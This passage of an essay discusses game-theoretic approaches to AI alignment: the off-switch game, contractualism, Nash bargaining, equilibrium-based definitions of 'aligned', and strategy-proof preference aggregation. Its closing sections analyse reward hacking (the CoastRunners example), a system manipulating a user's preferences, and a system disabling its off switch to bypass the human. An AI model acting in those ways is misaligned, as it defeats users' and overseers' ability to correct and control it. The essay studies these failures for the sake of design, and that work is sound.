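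Spizzirri also discusses *assistance games*, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. They seem to avoid the problem by assuming that the human has a utility function and using her behaviour only to estimate it. He replies that this moves the is-ought gap into the assumption, because a system can be unsure which utility function Ann has but must assume that she has one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri thinks that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single ranking of outcomes could represent them completely.

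If Berlin is right, some off-switch games have no correct payoffs. The attic is an easy case, because Ann only has to compare losing her papers with keeping them. If a system asks her whether to report her brother to the police, it may be that neither answer is better by her own values and that they aren't equally good either. The theorem assumes that the action is worth some definite amount to her, so it does not apply in that case. But Berlin's view is disputed, and a model that fails in hard cases can still be useful in easy ones like the attic.

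### Whether agreement can supply the missing premise

If the value premise can't come from observation, perhaps the people affected can agree on one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true moral principles for AI.

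Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop a version of this idea in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. By *contractualism* they mean the view that people with different aims should act on the agreement they would reach under fair conditions. Each party must expect the agreement to leave them better off, and nobody may deceive, manipulate or coerce the others. AI systems can't hold a full negotiation before every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose that the systems choose among less demanding approximations. A system could apply a rule that people have already accepted, ask what would happen if everyone did the same thing, or simulate the bargaining. For a new and important question, it could bring actual people together.

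They measure the quality of an agreement by multiplying the parties' gains, a rule John Nash proposed for bargaining. Suppose Ann and Ben share ten hours a week of a household robot's time, and each values every hour equally. If neither gets any time without an agreement, the product is largest when each has five hours (5 × 5 = 25). But suppose Ann holds the only key to the cupboard where the robot is kept, so that if they don't agree, she can still use the robot for four hours and Ben gets none. Then only her hours above four count as a gain, and the product is largest when she gets seven hours and Ben three (3 × 3 = 9).

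Whether seven hours is fair depends on how Ann got the key. If she bought the robot, Ben may have little to complain about, but if she took the key from his desk, she benefits under the calculation from having taken it. A theorist can rule out such gains, as Gauthier did, but only by adopting a moral premise before the bargaining starts.

The choice of formula also affects the answer. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has a key, but Ann gets twice as much out of each hour as Ben does. The total benefit is largest if she has all ten hours, but the product of their benefits is still largest if they have five each. Levine and colleagues mention total benefit as an alternative measure, along with the principle that nobody could reasonably reject the result. They don't claim that bargaining theory shows which is right, and they hope that researchers who reject contractualism will adapt their approach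 to other ideals.

Their formula for choosing among the approximations raises the same problem in a less obvious way. The system subtracts each method's computing cost from the expected product of gains. Suppose applying a rule yields a product of 20 at a cost of 1, while simulating the bargaining yields 25 at a cost of 10. The rule scores 19 and the simulation 15, so the system applies the rule. If someone measures Ann's gains in units half as large, her numbers double, and so do the products. The rule then scores 39 and the simulation 40, so the system simulates the bargaining, although nothing about Ann, Ben or the costs has changed. Since standard game theory does not compare payoffs between people, it gives no reason to prefer either scale. The designers have to choose one, and so decide how much Ann's gains count against computing costs.

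Appealing to agreement therefore moves the is-ought gap to a different premise. Whether people would agree to an arrangement under certain conditions is a factual question, though a hard one. But it takes a value premise to say that a system ought to act on their agreement, and further value premises to settle who takes part, where they start and what makes the conditions fair. The first premise is especially doubtful when a system only simulates the agreement. If Ann would have sold her car for a fair price, that doesn't entitle anyone to take the car and leave the money.

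Replacing one premise with another can still be progress if more people can accept the new one. Hardly anyone who thinks about it accepts that machines ought to copy what people do. Far more people could accept that a system shouldn't impose one party's wishes on everyone else. When people actually agree, they may also gain new reasons, such as a reason to keep their word.

Spizzirri objects to a related attempt to derive values from a rational procedure, because someone must first specify the procedure and philosophers disagree about which one to use. This is true, so designers who rely on agreement must defend their procedure, but their defence may still succeed.

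### Testing an objective once the aim is settled

An overseer can also state her value premise openly and use game theory only for design, much as doctors set the aim of more transplants and economists designed the exchanges. A model can help her find out whether an objective stays stable under competition, whether people or the system can game it, and whether she can still correct it later, but not whether the aim is good.

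*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work as of August 2026. In the most common model, two versions of a language model answer the same question, and each one's payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer. Cai and colleagues call a version "aligned" if it forms an equilibrium with itself, which in the simplest form of the game means that no rival would win more than half of the comparisons against it.

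The definition is useful when a single score can't represent people's preferences. Suppose three groups of equal size compare a blunt, a cautious and a humorous answer.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Blunt | Cautious | Humorous |
| 2 | Cautious | Humorous | Blunt |
| 3 | Humorous | Blunt | Cautious |

Two groups out of three prefer a blunt answer to a cautious one, two prefer cautious to humorous, and two prefer humorous to blunt. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and whichever answer a developer picks, two groups prefer another. As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to give each answer one third of the time. Developers can measure how far a system is from equilibrium by calculating how much the best rival could gain against it. According to Cai and colleagues, some earlier methods only train a system to do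 well against one fixed opponent, so they don't guarantee that it would do well against a stronger one.

But "aligned" here means only that no rival system would do better with the people who compare the answers. If 80 per cent of them prefer flattery to accuracy, the flattering system is in equilibrium and the accurate one is not. An overseer who wants accuracy can learn from the model that this objective will reliably produce flattery, and so has good reason to change the objective.

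People can also game an objective by misreporting what they want. Suppose three organisations tell a developer how cautious its system should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 5 and 8. If the developer uses the average, it sets the system to 5. The third organisation can raise this to about 5.7 by answering 10. If the developer uses the middle answer, the exaggeration has no effect. The third organisation could change the result only by answering below 5, which would make the system less cautious, the opposite of what it wants. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, as it is for applicants in Roth's clearing house.

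Cai and colleagues describe several recent studies of truthful reporting when groups have conflicting preferences, and note that methods which combine groups' interests into one measure of welfare depend strongly on the measure chosen. The middle answer has this problem too. It gives no extra weight to an organisation whose members would suffer most from a careless system. An overseer who thinks it should must give up some protection against exaggeration or find another rule.

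A system may also game its objective without help from people. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that was supposed to win a boat race in the video game CoastRunners. It learned to get a high score by crashing round in circles, and never finished the course. As soon as its designers watched it play, they could see that the score was a poor substitute for winning.

The problem is harder to notice when the system can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including with technology, and argues that overseers therefore can't treat preferences as a fixed target. In the off-switch game, chance settles what the papers are worth to Ann before the system does anything. Suppose instead that the system can persuade her to stop caring about them, and that its designers told it to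 count whatever she prefers afterwards. Throwing out the papers is then worth 4 for certain, compared with 2.4 for asking her honestly. The overseer can't simply forbid all influence, because a friend who helped Ann let go of old letters might be doing her a kindness. Kanwal and Tran would allow changes that people endorse on reflection and limit manipulation, but someone still has to decide where the limit is.

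The off-switch game suggests that an overseer who wants to be able to correct a system should make it uncertain about its objective, but only as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Suppose each question lowers Ann's payoff by 0.1 because it takes up her time, she always judges correctly, and the system is rightly 99 per cent sure that a box is rubbish. Acting is worth 3.91 and asking 3.86, so the system shouldn't interrupt her. If its designers had made it act as though the chance were only 60 per cent, it would ask about every such box. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that such artificial doubt makes a system easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

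They also acknowledge an important limitation of the game, which is that Ann's decision is the system's only source of information about what she wants. Suppose she errs 20 per cent of the time, but the system could disable its switch, read her old letters and work out what she wants with an error rate of 10 per cent. Asking her is worth 1.52 and bypassing her is worth 1.96, so a system that aims only at her payoff will bypass her. An overseer who wants Ann to keep the final decision must either give her control a value of more than 0.44 in the objective or make sure that the system cannot reach the switch.
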